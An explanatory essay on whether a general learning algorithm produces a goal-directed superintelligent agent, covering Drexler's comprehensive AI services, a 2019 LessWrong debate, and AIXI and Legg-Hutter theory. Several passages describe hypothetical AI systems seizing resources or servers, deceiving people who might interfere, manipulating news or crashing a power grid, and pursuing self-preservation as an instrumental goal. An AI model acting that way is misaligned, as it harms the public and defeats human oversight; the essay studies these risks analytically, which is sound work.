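# Whether a general learning algorithm makes a superintelligent agent, and how superintelligence should be defined

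## The 2019 exchange and the ideas it depends on

Superintelligence means intelligence beyond the human level. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which abilities count, which humans set the standard and how large the margin must be. Many have also assumed that a superintelligent system would be an agent, a single entity that plans and acts in the world to achieve its own objectives. K. Eric Drexler disputed that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed a model called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which a large collection of AI services could have general ability up to and beyond the human level with no single agent in charge.

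Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the report in a LessWrong post, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which drew a long discussion. One reader thought Drexler's model was only one of many possibilities, including computer emulations of human brains and biological enhancement. Shah answered that CAIS was more likely than any single alternative, because it extends existing trends while most of the alternatives need something qualitatively new. One example was "the one true learning algorithm", a single procedure that could learn practically any task. If somebody found it, he wrote, an agent with general intelligence could arrive before CAIS did.

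A commenter posting as John_Maxwell replied, tentatively, that the algorithm would not by itself produce an agent. Maxwell argued that generality and goal-directedness (the degree to which the pursuit of an objective explains a system's behaviour) are probably independent. Classification systems, for instance, had become better and arguably more general without ever considering a strategy such as seizing other servers. One could therefore replace the algorithm in each of Drexler's services with the one true learning algorithm without making the services more agent-like. Superintelligence, as Maxwell understood the word, refers to a piece of computer code that learns better and faster than the brain's algorithms do, while using fewer computational resources.

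Shah mostly agreed about the swap, but he predicted that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would build an agent anyway for the economic benefits. He rejected the definition of superintelligence and considered CAIS itself an argument against it.

### Comprehensive AI services

The swap takes place inside a service, by which Shah means an AI system that produces bounded results for a task with limited time and resources. These limits don't apply to what the system knows, so superhuman language translation would count, even though a translator of that quality would need a detailed understanding of history, science and engineering.

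In Shah's summary, CAIS starts from how researchers already build AI systems. They choose a problem, define a space of possible solutions, write down an objective, and run an optimisation procedure that searches the space for a system that does well. Each step is a human task, and if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate these too. Better AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI. Drexler places this feedback in the research process as a whole, where stable systems build other stable systems and none has to modify itself, whereas older accounts placed it inside one machine that rewrites itself. When he wrote, programs could already search for better neural network designs, though people still had to define the search space.

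The collection of services is comprehensive because creating a service is itself a task, so one service can create others. When no existing system can do a job, this service might train a new system or combine several old ones. In Shah's example, the service-creating service cannot edit a genome, but it can create another service that learns how. The collection can therefore take on any task, although no single service can. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended capacity to develop new capabilities. He contrasts the collection with an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single, integrated system that has all the same functions and directs them toward goals in the world. He expected superintelligent services to come first and to leave little practical reason to build such an agent. He still thought agents were possible, and he warned that advanced services would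 make them easier to build.

Shah doubted the part about practical reasons. He observed that in computer vision and language processing, a single system trained on the whole task from input to output had tended to beat a combination of separately designed parts. He expected integrated agents to outperform services at most tasks once people could build them. Drexler (2023) wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years* that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas large language models (LLMs, systems that learn from vast quantities of text) let one general technology translate, summarise, converse and write code. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that AGI agents must be more complex than services, but he still judged that the world so far looked like one of AI services.

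That situation resembles Maxwell's thought experiment, in which one general learner underlies every service. However, the services that run on a language model share a trained model, which is the product of learning, whereas Maxwell was writing about the procedure that does the learning.

### Learning algorithms and trained models

A learning algorithm is a procedure that acquires skill from data or experience. A trained model is the result, usually a neural network with a particular set of numerical parameters. The two are easy to separate in software but hard in a person, because the same brain learns and performs, often at the same moment.

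Shah's illustration comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical score, the reward. A learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses the scores to adjust the system's policy, the rule that determines which action it takes in which situation. Actions that led to high scores become more frequent. Once training is over, an operator can run the policy without PPO. The policy then no longer learns, however long the system runs or however badly it does, but it may still be extremely competent.

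Drexler argues in a section of his report that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug or a neurological defect stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, her colleagues would still recognise her intelligence in the solutions she produced. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, since each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. They can pool the experience of many running copies (Drexler mentions self-driving cars that together supply millions of miles of driving experience a day), train an improved version centrally, and send it out as a download.

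The separation also matters for understanding reward. In Drexler's description, reward is a signal that the training process uses to shape the policy, and the finished policy can run without receiving any. A system trained by reinforcement learning therefore need not want reward. Knowing which algorithm produced a system is not enough to tell whether the system pursues anything, or what it pursues.

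A powerful learning algorithm also does not guarantee a capable product. Drexler notes that even an ideal, fully general learner could acquire any particular competence but not all of them, because its time, information and resources would be limited. Maxwell's definition would count an algorithm as superintelligent if it learned more efficiently than the brain in every domain, even if it had not yet seen any data and could do nothing useful. The same definition would exclude a frozen model that outperforms every human expert in its field if its training had used data inefficiently.

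Real systems may not fully maintain the separation. Shah thought Drexler had not addressed the actual worry about reinforcement learning, which concerns systems that learn or plan while in use. Some keep updating their parameters after release, and others have learned during training how to pick up new tasks on the spot. Even an ordinary frozen policy with access to external memory might carry out a planning process separate from the procedure that trained it. Some researchers want to remove the separation. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed say they aim to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations of it need constant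 updating.

Language models acquire broad knowledge from text with little or no action in any environment, and Drexler concluded from this that strong learning does not require a system to strive or act while it learns. These cases leave Maxwell's swap open to two readings. A developer might use the new algorithm only in training and then deploy a frozen model, as before, or might keep the algorithm running inside the service while people use it. The second arrangement gives the service a new ability to change, and it is much less obvious that its agency would stay the same.

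### Agents, planning horizons and scaffolds

"Agent" can have several meanings in the exchange. Shah told another commenter that if it means any system that takes actions in the real world, then services can be agents and factory robots already are. A stricter sense covers only systems that choose actions for their expected effect on the system's objective. Drexler's AGI agent must also have general ability and plan over long periods for open-ended goals. Shah read Drexler as arguing only against agents of this last kind. Maxwell's comment did not specify which sense it intended. Even if a swap did not turn a service into an AGI agent, it could still make the service more of an agent in the weaker senses.

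Formal definitions do not remove the difficulty by themselves. A common one comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Drexler points out that these conditions may be easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because neither can make inconsistent choices.

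Much of the disagreement about AGI agents depends on the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead a system weighs the consequences of its actions. Drexler gives the example of Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. However intelligent the system became, gathering extra resources for future use would only waste effort. But a system with a narrow subject can still have a long horizon if its goal has no stopping point. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a system with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

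A limit on running time is not enough either. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in Shah's thread, imagined asking a plan-making service for a plan to cure cancer. The service might finish within an hour and still produce a plan that takes decades and involves deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah accepted that the troubling subgoals could appear "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He felt that this would be easier to deal with but admitted he could not really say why. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task and would want people to divide it into narrower ones. If so, part of the safety of CAIS comes from how people set the tasks, and changing the learning algorithm would not affect that part.

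Dai then asked why someone could not connect a plan maker to a plan executor, and connect both to the internet so that they could call on other services. Engineers now call the software that does this a scaffold, or harness. It gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. Shah thought that Drexler would not call Dai's assembly an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system toward a single goal and its aim would depend on what the user asked the plan maker to do. He also pointed out that a person could read the plan before the executor carried it out, but he granted that this did not clearly solve any major problem. The assembly is still plainly an agent in the weaker senses of the word.

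The example matters for Maxwell's argument because connecting the plan maker to the executor does not change the learning algorithms behind them. If the combined system is more of an agent than its parts, agency can increase without any change in learning. This supports treating agency and learning as distinct. It also means that keeping the algorithm unchanged does not ensure that a service will remain only a service.

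### Three questions

The exchange mixes three questions that need different kinds of evidence. One is whether getting better at learning many kinds of tasks causes a system to pursue goals. Answering it requires evidence that distinguishes what general learning ability causes from what merely tends to accompany it.

Another question is whether changing a service's learning algorithm changes its agency if its task, inputs, outputs and resource limits stay the same. Shah's position was roughly that it does not, but he still expected general learners to end up inside agents because people will choose to put them there.

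It remains an open question whether superintelligence should be defined by a system's ability to learn or by what it can do, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. Experiments on agency cannot settle this, since a highly efficient learner and a highly competent frozen model might each have goals or lack them. The choice of definition determines which systems count as superintelligent, and therefore what people are predicting when they forecast the arrival of superintelligence.

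## Arguments about whether general ability brings goals with it

Maxwell described generality and goal-directedness as "orthogonal", meaning they vary independently. A weak version is that a system can be general without pursuing goals, and a single example would prove it. A stronger version is that making a system more general does not tend to make it more goal-directed. Maxwell's argument about replacing the algorithm inside a service depends on the stronger version, which is a claim about what training usually produces.

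The word also recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom was writing about which goals an intelligent system might have, whereas Maxwell doubted that it needs to have any. Drexler connects the two ideas by reasoning that if great intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve the goal of completing one limited task. A system with that goal would gain nothing from what Bostrom calls convergent instrumental goals, the subgoals that help with almost any long-term aim: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. This reasoning shows that such a system is possible, but not how often training would produce one.

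### Classifiers and translators

Maxwell's evidence was that classifiers, which assign labels to inputs such as photographs, had become more accurate and arguably more general without considering seizing other servers. Extending the argument to superintelligence also requires the premise that this trend will continue. Maxwell thought it plausible that it would, until the algorithms were superhuman in all domains. In Maxwell's view, people can go wrong when they treat a superintelligent system as a generic process for achieving goals and ignore how it works inside. Only the details of an algorithm can show whether the options it searches include seizing servers.

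Classifiers show that accuracy can improve a great deal without any goals appearing, but they are poor evidence about systems that can make plans and carry them out. A classifier only outputs labels. It has no action that could take over a server, and usually no information that servers exist. The argument from classifiers also changes the meaning of "general" partway through. At the start it means handling more kinds of input, but by the end it includes planning, negotiation and computer security.

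Another commenter in Shah's thread suggested a better test, route-finding software. Google Maps searches for the best way from A to B and can plan around obstacles, yet people normally think of it as a tool. It plans using only the routes and obstacles on its map. A thermostat is far simpler, but its data are more closely connected to the physical world. Planning ability and contact with the world can therefore vary separately. Acting and learning can too. The model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, learned nothing from the attack, according to an article from the University of Sydney.

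Drexler's example of machine translation extends the point to knowledge. Google trained the system he describes on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A multilingual version handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than the model for a single pair had used, and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal encodings in Google's multilingual systems, whatever the language. The systems had become more general, but they still only turned one piece of text into another.

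The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, argued that combining services to perform new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. Shah used the translation example to answer that broad understanding is compatible with a bounded task. This example is stronger evidence than the classifiers, because translating a text about a plan well requires some understanding of plans but never requires choosing one. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation in this respect, and he warns that similar understanding would create enormous risks in autonomous corporations that maximised profit without constraint. A system might therefore get a long-term goal from the task people give it, though not from its broad knowledge.

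### Optimisation as a constraint

Drexler also argues that optimising a system for a limited task makes its behaviour narrower. Engineers who tune a car for racing, for example, give up room for passengers. In an AI system, abilities that do not help with the task still use memory, computation and training effort. If developers penalise this use of resources, stronger optimisation should remove the unneeded abilities, including the ability to make elaborate plans about the outside world. Drexler therefore expects the optimised components of an AI development system to have no spare capacity for thinking about world domination.

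Drexler says this requires an objective that is limited in space, time and scope, and that penalises the system for using resources and for side effects that matter to people. Shah's summary includes the further assumption that a planning process looking for strange strategies will typically find none that helps, so training will eliminate that process. One commenter disagreed, arguing that it is easy to break out of the intended way of doing a task because any restriction has many loopholes and nobody knows how to tell what counts as one. If a strange strategy does improve the score, optimisation will strengthen it.

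Drexler claims that an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path and that an efficient path planner will never translate. This follows if developers optimise each system for one task. But if they train a single system to do both, both abilities are useful and optimisation preserves them. A very efficient general learner would also acquire each additional skill more easily, so there would be less reason to leave it out.

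Drexler responds by separating human-like skills from human-like goals. He accepts that general intelligence may require human-like learning, in which a system explores the world and seeks new experiences. People also have life goals, but he argues that these do not emerge naturally from using curiosity, imagination and imitation to learn bounded tasks, however many there are. Developers might also transfer the useful skills to a compact system that lacks problematic goals. He still thinks this kind of learning brings special risks. One of his examples is the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. The case shows that an ordinary commercial service can have an objective that concerns how people behave. It does not show general skill creating a goal, because XiaoIce's developers chose the objective.

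### Whether a time limit prevents the seizure of resources

Shah had said that a service could be approximately rational in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, provided that its utility function was bounded. In the comments under his own post, Ngo replied with a case in which such a service discovers that it could seize many more resources and use them to increase its utility. If it does not seize them, he argued, it is not rational with respect to that utility function. If it does, it seems unsafe and no longer fits Drexler's description of a service that uses bounded resources.

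Shah answered that the service would seize the resources, but he hoped it would have no way to seize a large quantity and use them productively before reaching its bound. He meant a bound on time, not on the maximum value of the utility function. A system that receives at most one point for completing a task can still improve its expected score by raising its chance of success from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and extra resources might help it do so. A deadline protects against this if seizing the resources takes too long, or if they would be of little use once the system had them.

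A simple model makes this condition explicit. Suppose that a service runs for a total time *T* and that its score is proportional to the work it completes. It can spend time *s* acquiring resources, during which it completes no work, and then work *k* times as fast. Seizing the resources increases its score if

*k*(*T* − *s*) > *T*, or equivalently *s* < *T*(1 − 1/*k*).

A service that runs for one hour and could become ten times as fast by seizing more computers gains from doing so if the seizure takes less than 54 minutes. If the extra computers would make it only 10 per cent faster, the seizure must take less than about five and a half minutes. Extra computers make little difference to translating one sentence, so there is almost no incentive to seize them.

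Shah's hope therefore depends on the task and on how quickly the service can acquire resources. General ability can make an existing goal more dangerous without adding a new one, because a more capable service might acquire resources faster, which would make the same time limit less protective.

If the service were charged for resources, as Drexler proposes, it would seize them only if the benefit exceeded the charge. But the objective would have to count resources that the service took without permission, and a developer might not anticipate every way of taking them. In Drexler's example of a much less bounded objective, a system trained by reinforcement learning has access to the internet and must maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make the bet pay.

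### The trouble with "expected utility maximiser"

Dai thought the definitions in Ngo's discussion were a problem, because "service" covered everything from image classifiers to strategic planners and AI researchers, and the more advanced services were hard to distinguish from AGI. Dai considered AGI a crisper concept, which he took to mean something that approximates an expected utility maximiser. Ngo objected that this was a property an AGI might have, not part of the definition. He saw it as an open empirical question whether the first system able to do everything people expect of an AGI would have that property.

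Shah was willing to use the phrase as a rough description of Drexler's AGI agent, but he thought it was empty if taken literally, because all behaviour maximises some expected utility. Any system, even a rock, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns one to exactly what the system does and zero to every other course of behaviour. Knowing that a system maximises some utility function therefore gives no information about what it will do next.

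In his original proposal, Dai had meant that an AGI's internal reasoning resembles that of an expected utility maximiser, but he saw that this would still include systems whose goals concerned only abstract worlds or short periods, or that lacked general intelligence. He then suggested instead defining an AGI as something that tries to direct the future according to a preference ordering (a ranking of outcomes, possibly incomplete) and has a wide range of abilities for doing so.

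Shah replied that one could describe a calculator as having preferences, but the description would be useless. He thought it also poorly described the policies that reinforcement learning produced at the time, which seemed to execute learned behaviour that they could not easily adjust when circumstances changed. He said that theorem proving and early rule-based AI might plausibly have led to general intelligence without the inner workings of a utility maximiser.

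Shah found it more reasonable to attribute preferences to the training process and the resulting policy together. So in Maxwell's swap, developers who leave the new algorithm running inside the service release the combination that Shah thought came closer to having preferences.

### The argument from human intelligence

Ngo argues that, in the absence of better evidence, we should expect AGI to have open-ended goals, as people do. Humans are the only general intelligence anyone has observed, and they are individuals who pursue such goals. They acquired their intelligence through fairly unconstrained interaction with the world, both over the history of the species and in each person's life. Ngo adds that AI progress may depend largely on semi-random search with a great deal of computing power, as evolution did, and less on principled design.

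A commenter on Ngo's post replied that the result depends on what the search selects for. Evolution selected for reproductive success, and the organisms best at reproducing tended to be agents. AI researchers select programs that make money or impress other researchers, so the search could produce services if services do those things best. Drexler similarly argues that agency in the outside world is optional for software, because engineers can copy it, train it on data from many sources and run it only on demand, whereas organisms need general life skills, learn from their own experience and must exist continuously.

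Shah preferred to base predictions about AI on how earlier technologies had developed. Ngo answered that no earlier technology had resembled either a unified AGI agent or a distributed system able to do every human task, so evolution was still the most relevant precedent. Shah called this "reference class tennis", a dispute in which each side counters the other's comparison with one of its own, and he agreed that evolution deserved some weight.

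The human example should carry modest weight. Humans have general intelligence, but they also have bodies to keep alive and a long history of selection for reproduction, and we cannot tell from one example which of these features produces open-ended goals. However, the commenter's reply does not show that services will win out over agents, because the same selection for profit will favour agents if they turn out to make the most money.

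Ngo also suspected that researchers would favour agents because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Shah found this argument weak, since the researchers he knew thought about their systems much more concretely, even when they worked on reinforcement learning. Ngo said he would withdraw the objection if most researchers took AGI from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with correct answers, as seriously as AGI from reinforcement learning. Shah thought they had good reasons to take it less seriously, chiefly that supervised learning limits a system to human performance.

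### Powerful services and weak ones

Ngo summarizes his objections to CAIS as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Weak services are adequate only if complex tasks divide into separate pieces. Ngo's counterexample is writing his own post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how CAIS would divide that work between a service that understood ideas and another that wrote essays. Ngo accepts that an AGI might have distinct parts, but he expects better results if training determines what the parts do than if people must specify or understand each one. He argues that calling the parts services is pointless unless their tasks are known, because one could also call each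 lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the usual ways.

Ngo adds an argument from efficiency. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed similar faculties, developers could save effort by unifying them, and save more if the unified system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He thinks such a system would be the sort of AGI that safety researchers worry about.

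This last step does not follow from the others. After corresponding with Drexler, Shah distinguished how integrated a system is from whether it has long-term goals. He agreed with Ngo about integration, and expected opaque, well-integrated systems to gradually replace transparent, modular ones on any particular task. But he thought it reasonable to predict that the integrated systems would still specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans. His remaining worry was inner optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. That objective may differ from the one their developers intended.

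Ngo's argument about an overseer is harder to dismiss. Some system must decide how to combine the available services when a new task arrives. To carry out and monitor complex plans, this overseer would need superhuman planning ability, extensive knowledge of the world and probably training episodes of any length. If it were goal-oriented, it could use all the other services to achieve its goals. However, the long planning horizon would come from the overseer's job, not from the algorithm that trained it.

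Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of bounded services, and Shah said he would make the same argument. In an example from Shah's thread, people might divide policing, which seems to require a goal-directed agent, into subtasks that no longer look agent-like, such as checking surveillance for violations of rules. Shah and Ngo agreed that much of their disagreement was about how far people can divide tasks this way.

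A company might also choose to give a system an open-ended goal. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on the way another AI implements it. The company removes the executive, combines the two AIs and tells the merged system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed that this scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

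Ngo and Shah differed on how likely people were to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Drexler's report argues that competition gives companies little incentive to do so, since the stakes are high, speed matters less than in tactical decisions, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. Shah expected people to supervise such systems much as he used Google Maps, following its directions but checking that it had not chosen a closed road. Ngo thought this amounted to letting an AI do as it liked while a person stood ready to stop it, with the AI as chief executive and the humans as the board of directors. Shah replied that people have considerable control over chief executives, at least compared with the control they would have over a superintelligent AGI pursuing a long-term goal.

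### Whether people would build an agent anyway

Shah largely rejected the claim that a general learner is an agent, but he predicted that somebody would use one to build an agent. His prediction depends on the order in which technologies arrive. If services develop gradually, they may already provide most of the economic benefits by the time an AGI agent becomes possible. If somebody finds the one true learning algorithm first, those benefits are still available to whoever builds an agent. This economic incentive would exist even if the algorithm had no tendency to produce goals.

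Dai doubted that the gradual path would delay agents for long. He asked why someone would not assemble an AGI from services, or use services to design one, as soon as they could. Shah thought Drexler would answer that services could already do any task an AGI could, although Shah himself expected unified agents to work better. Dai replied that the chance to take over the world before anyone had prepared a defence would motivate many people. Shah suspected that Drexler would deny that an AGI had such an advantage. Dai pointed out that Drexler had discussed at length how the world could use a period of unopposed preparation to defend itself against AGI agents, which would have been unnecessary if they had no such advantage.

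Dai then examined the sections of the report that Shah had recommended and found arguments that AGI would not arrive before comprehensive services, but very little to show that it would arrive later. The main exception was Drexler's claim that an AGI agent must integrate its abilities in a single, autonomous, self-modifying system. Dai did not see why integration should add much complexity, and proposed connecting a plan maker to a plan executor. Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone, but he shared Drexler's intuition that very long-term planning was harder in some fundamental way. One of his reasons, which was likely to weaken as systems improved, was that the machine learning systems of 2019 were good at learning tasks and bad at explicit reasoning.

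Drexler argues that economic and military competition create demand for particular services, not for agents with open-ended goals. But he also expects people to create AGI unless somebody prevents it, because so many dream of doing so. His forecast is therefore closer to Shah's than the title of one of his sections, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", might suggest. He sees no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

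The writer Gwern Branwen gives a competitive reason for building agent AIs, which choose and carry out actions, rather than tool AIs, which supply information or perform a limited function. As Shah recalled the argument, agents will outcompete tools because they can optimise things that tools cannot, including their own thinking. Shah replied that CAIS has separate services for improving AI, so its other services would also keep improving. He still agreed with Branwen's conclusion, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

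Branwen's argument, as Shah described it, is about competition between systems, and it could be correct even if no tool ever developed a goal by becoming more capable. The commenter who introduced the argument in Shah's thread summarised it as the claim that any tool AI "wants" to become an agent, which, taken literally, would be a claim about the goals of tools.

Ngo thought that the eventual arrival of agents should determine what safety researchers focus on. He argued that if AGI agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the greater threat as long as the chance of people eventually building them is above 10 per cent. Shah agreed that this was literally true but disputed Ngo's inference from it. He thought that if services came first, people might use them to build global systems that could control any new AGI. He put the chance of something like this at perhaps 5 per cent,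 a figure he described as completely made up.

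## What formal theory says about learners and agents

Maxwell and Shah were discussing an algorithm that nobody had built. A mathematical theory describes its ideal form, which no computer could run, and its equations separate learning from choosing actions. Ray Solomonoff published the learning part in 1964. Marcus Hutter later added a rule for choosing actions and called the result AIXI.

### A learner with two hypotheses

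A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A machine is either good or bad. Each time someone uses it, it succeeds with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and otherwise it fails. A learner starts out considering the two kinds equally likely, then sees the machine succeed twice.

The good kind would produce two successes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the bad kind with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Because the starting weights were equal, Bayes's rule gives the good kind a new weight of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or 0.877. The bad kind keeps the remaining 0.123. To predict the next result, the learner averages the two success rates using these weights:

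0.877 × 0.8 + 0.123 × 0.3 = 0.738.

The calculation needs a set of hypotheses, a starting weight for each, and a rule for revising the weights, but not a goal.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor does the same thing with every hypothesis that a computer program can express. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Simpler hypotheses get more:

*w*(*ν*) = 2^(−*K*(*ν*)).

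Here *ν* (nu) is a hypothesis, which assigns a probability to every sequence of data, and *w*(*ν*) is its starting weight. *K*(*ν*) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, but most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves.

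This weighting is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Shane Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence tests reward the same preference. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

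The predictor's probability for a sequence *x* is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give it:

*ξ*(*x*) = Σ *w*(*ν*) *ν*(*x*).

As data arrive, hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight, as the bad kind of machine did. A short argument shows how well this works. Let *μ* (mu) be the process that really generates the data. The sum *ξ*(*x*) includes the term *w*(*μ*)*μ*(*x*), so it cannot be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives

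−log₂ *ξ*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *μ*(*x*) + *K*(*μ*).

The left side is the predictor's total penalty, where each outcome adds −log₂ *p* bits if the predictor gave it probability *p*. The right side is the total penalty of a predictor that knew the true process from the start, plus the complexity of that process. If a 1,000-bit program describes the process, the total penalty of Solomonoff's predictor is at most 1,000 bits larger than that of the informed predictor, however long the sequence continues. Its average excess penalty per prediction therefore shrinks towards zero.

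*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes Solomonoff's predictor as the most data-efficient way to predict, on average over all computable environments. In its use of data, it is the closest thing in the theory to Maxwell's one true learning algorithm. Maxwell also wanted the algorithm to use fewer computational resources than the brain, but Solomonoff's predictor is defined without regard to computation, and it outputs only probabilities.

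### From prediction to choice

AIXI puts this predictor inside a system that acts. At each step the system takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r* between 0 and 1. The history *h* is everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis *ν* is now an environment, which gives the probability of each percept after any history and action, and *ξ* is again the weighted mixture of all of them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI as the system that always takes the action with the highest value under *ξ*. Written out in full, the rule is

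chosen action = argmax *Q*(*h*, *a*),

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = Σ *ξ*(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [(1 − *γ*)*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*hae*, *a′*)].

"Argmax" means the action *a* that makes *Q* largest. In the second line, the sum runs over every possible percept, and the maximum runs over every possible next action *a′*. *Q* appears on both sides, so the calculation has to cover every possible sequence of future actions and percepts.

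| Symbol | Meaning | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | length of the shortest description of an environment | learning |
| *w* | weight on an environment, revised after each percept | learning |
| *ξ* | predicted probability of the next percept | learning |
| *r* | reward contained in the percept | both: the learner predicts it, the choice rule pursues it |
| *γ* (gamma) | discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count | choice |
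| max, argmax | selection of the best action, later and now | choice |
| *Q* | expected discounted reward after an action | both |

Reward is the only raw input that the learner and the choice rule both use. The learner predicts it like any other number, such as a temperature reading, and only the choice rule ranks high rewards above low ones.

The discount factor sets the planning horizon. Legg and Hutter calculate that with *γ* = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 when it is a hundred steps away, so the system will not plan further than about 20 steps ahead. No discounting scheme is uniquely correct for tasks of unlimited length, as Genewein and colleagues note, so someone has to choose one. Two copies of AIXI with the same predictor and the same data could therefore have very different planning horizons, such as a minute and a century.

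### One learner in three systems

The machine example illustrates the difference with numbers. The machine has succeeded twice, and the learner predicts another success with probability 0.738. There is now also a safe option known to succeed with probability 0.75.

A forecaster only has to report 0.738. A one-step chooser uses the same number to pick the option more likely to succeed on the next try. It takes the safe option, because 0.75 is greater than 0.738.

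A planner with ten tries left does better by using the machine first. One plan is to continue with the machine if the first try succeeds and switch to the safe option for good if it fails. The first try yields 0.012 fewer expected successes than the safe option would. But a third success would raise the machine's predicted rate to 0.775, and nine more tries at that rate would yield 0.225 more expected successes than the safe option. The chance of reaching this position is 0.738, so the information adds about 0.166 expected successes. Overall, the plan yields 7.654 expected successes, which is 0.154 more than the 7.5 from always choosing the safe option. A planner that could also switch options later would do at least as well. Even with only two tries left, the machine is the better first choice, though by less than 0.01 expected successes.

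The three systems have the same hypotheses, weights and updating rule, but the forecaster does not choose actions. The one-step chooser is an agent in the sense that it selects actions for their expected effect on an objective. The planner does this too, and will also accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Like the planner, AIXI explores when what it might learn is worth more than the reward it gives up.

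Suppose a more efficient learner replaces this one and has already learned that the machine is the good kind. The forecaster now outputs 0.8, and both choosers use the machine. The one-step chooser acts differently and succeeds more often, but it still plans only one step ahead. Maxwell was right that, in systems built this way, a better learning algorithm does not add a goal or lengthen the planning horizon.

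However, the choice rule affects what the learner learns, so two systems can start with the same learning algorithm and end up with different knowledge. With its original learner, the one-step chooser never uses the machine again and gets no more data about it, whereas the planner uses it again and does get more data. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) states more generally that accurate predictions along the histories a system has visited do not establish the value of actions it has not tried.

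### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence. Their informal definition is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the formal version is

Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*(*μ*) *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Υ (upsilon) is the score, and *π* is the agent's policy. The sum runs over every computable environment *μ* whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, and *w*(*μ*) = 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the same simplicity weight as before. The cap on total reward makes a discount factor unnecessary, because each environment already determines how much early and late rewards are worth. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

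IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions were followed by reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

In another of their examples, two programs learn from their history in essentially the same way but choose actions differently. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding gives about five times as much reward as resting twice. A program that keeps statistics on past rewards and maximises only the next one will rest, apart from occasional random moves. A program that maximises the sum of its estimates of the next two rewards will climb. The second program scores higher because it looks further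 ahead.

The score therefore measures learning and choosing together. It rewards fast learning from data, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards while it learns. It does not count how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that resource limits should not be part of the definition, since people would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Maxwell's definition counts efficiency in both data and computation, and does not require an objective.

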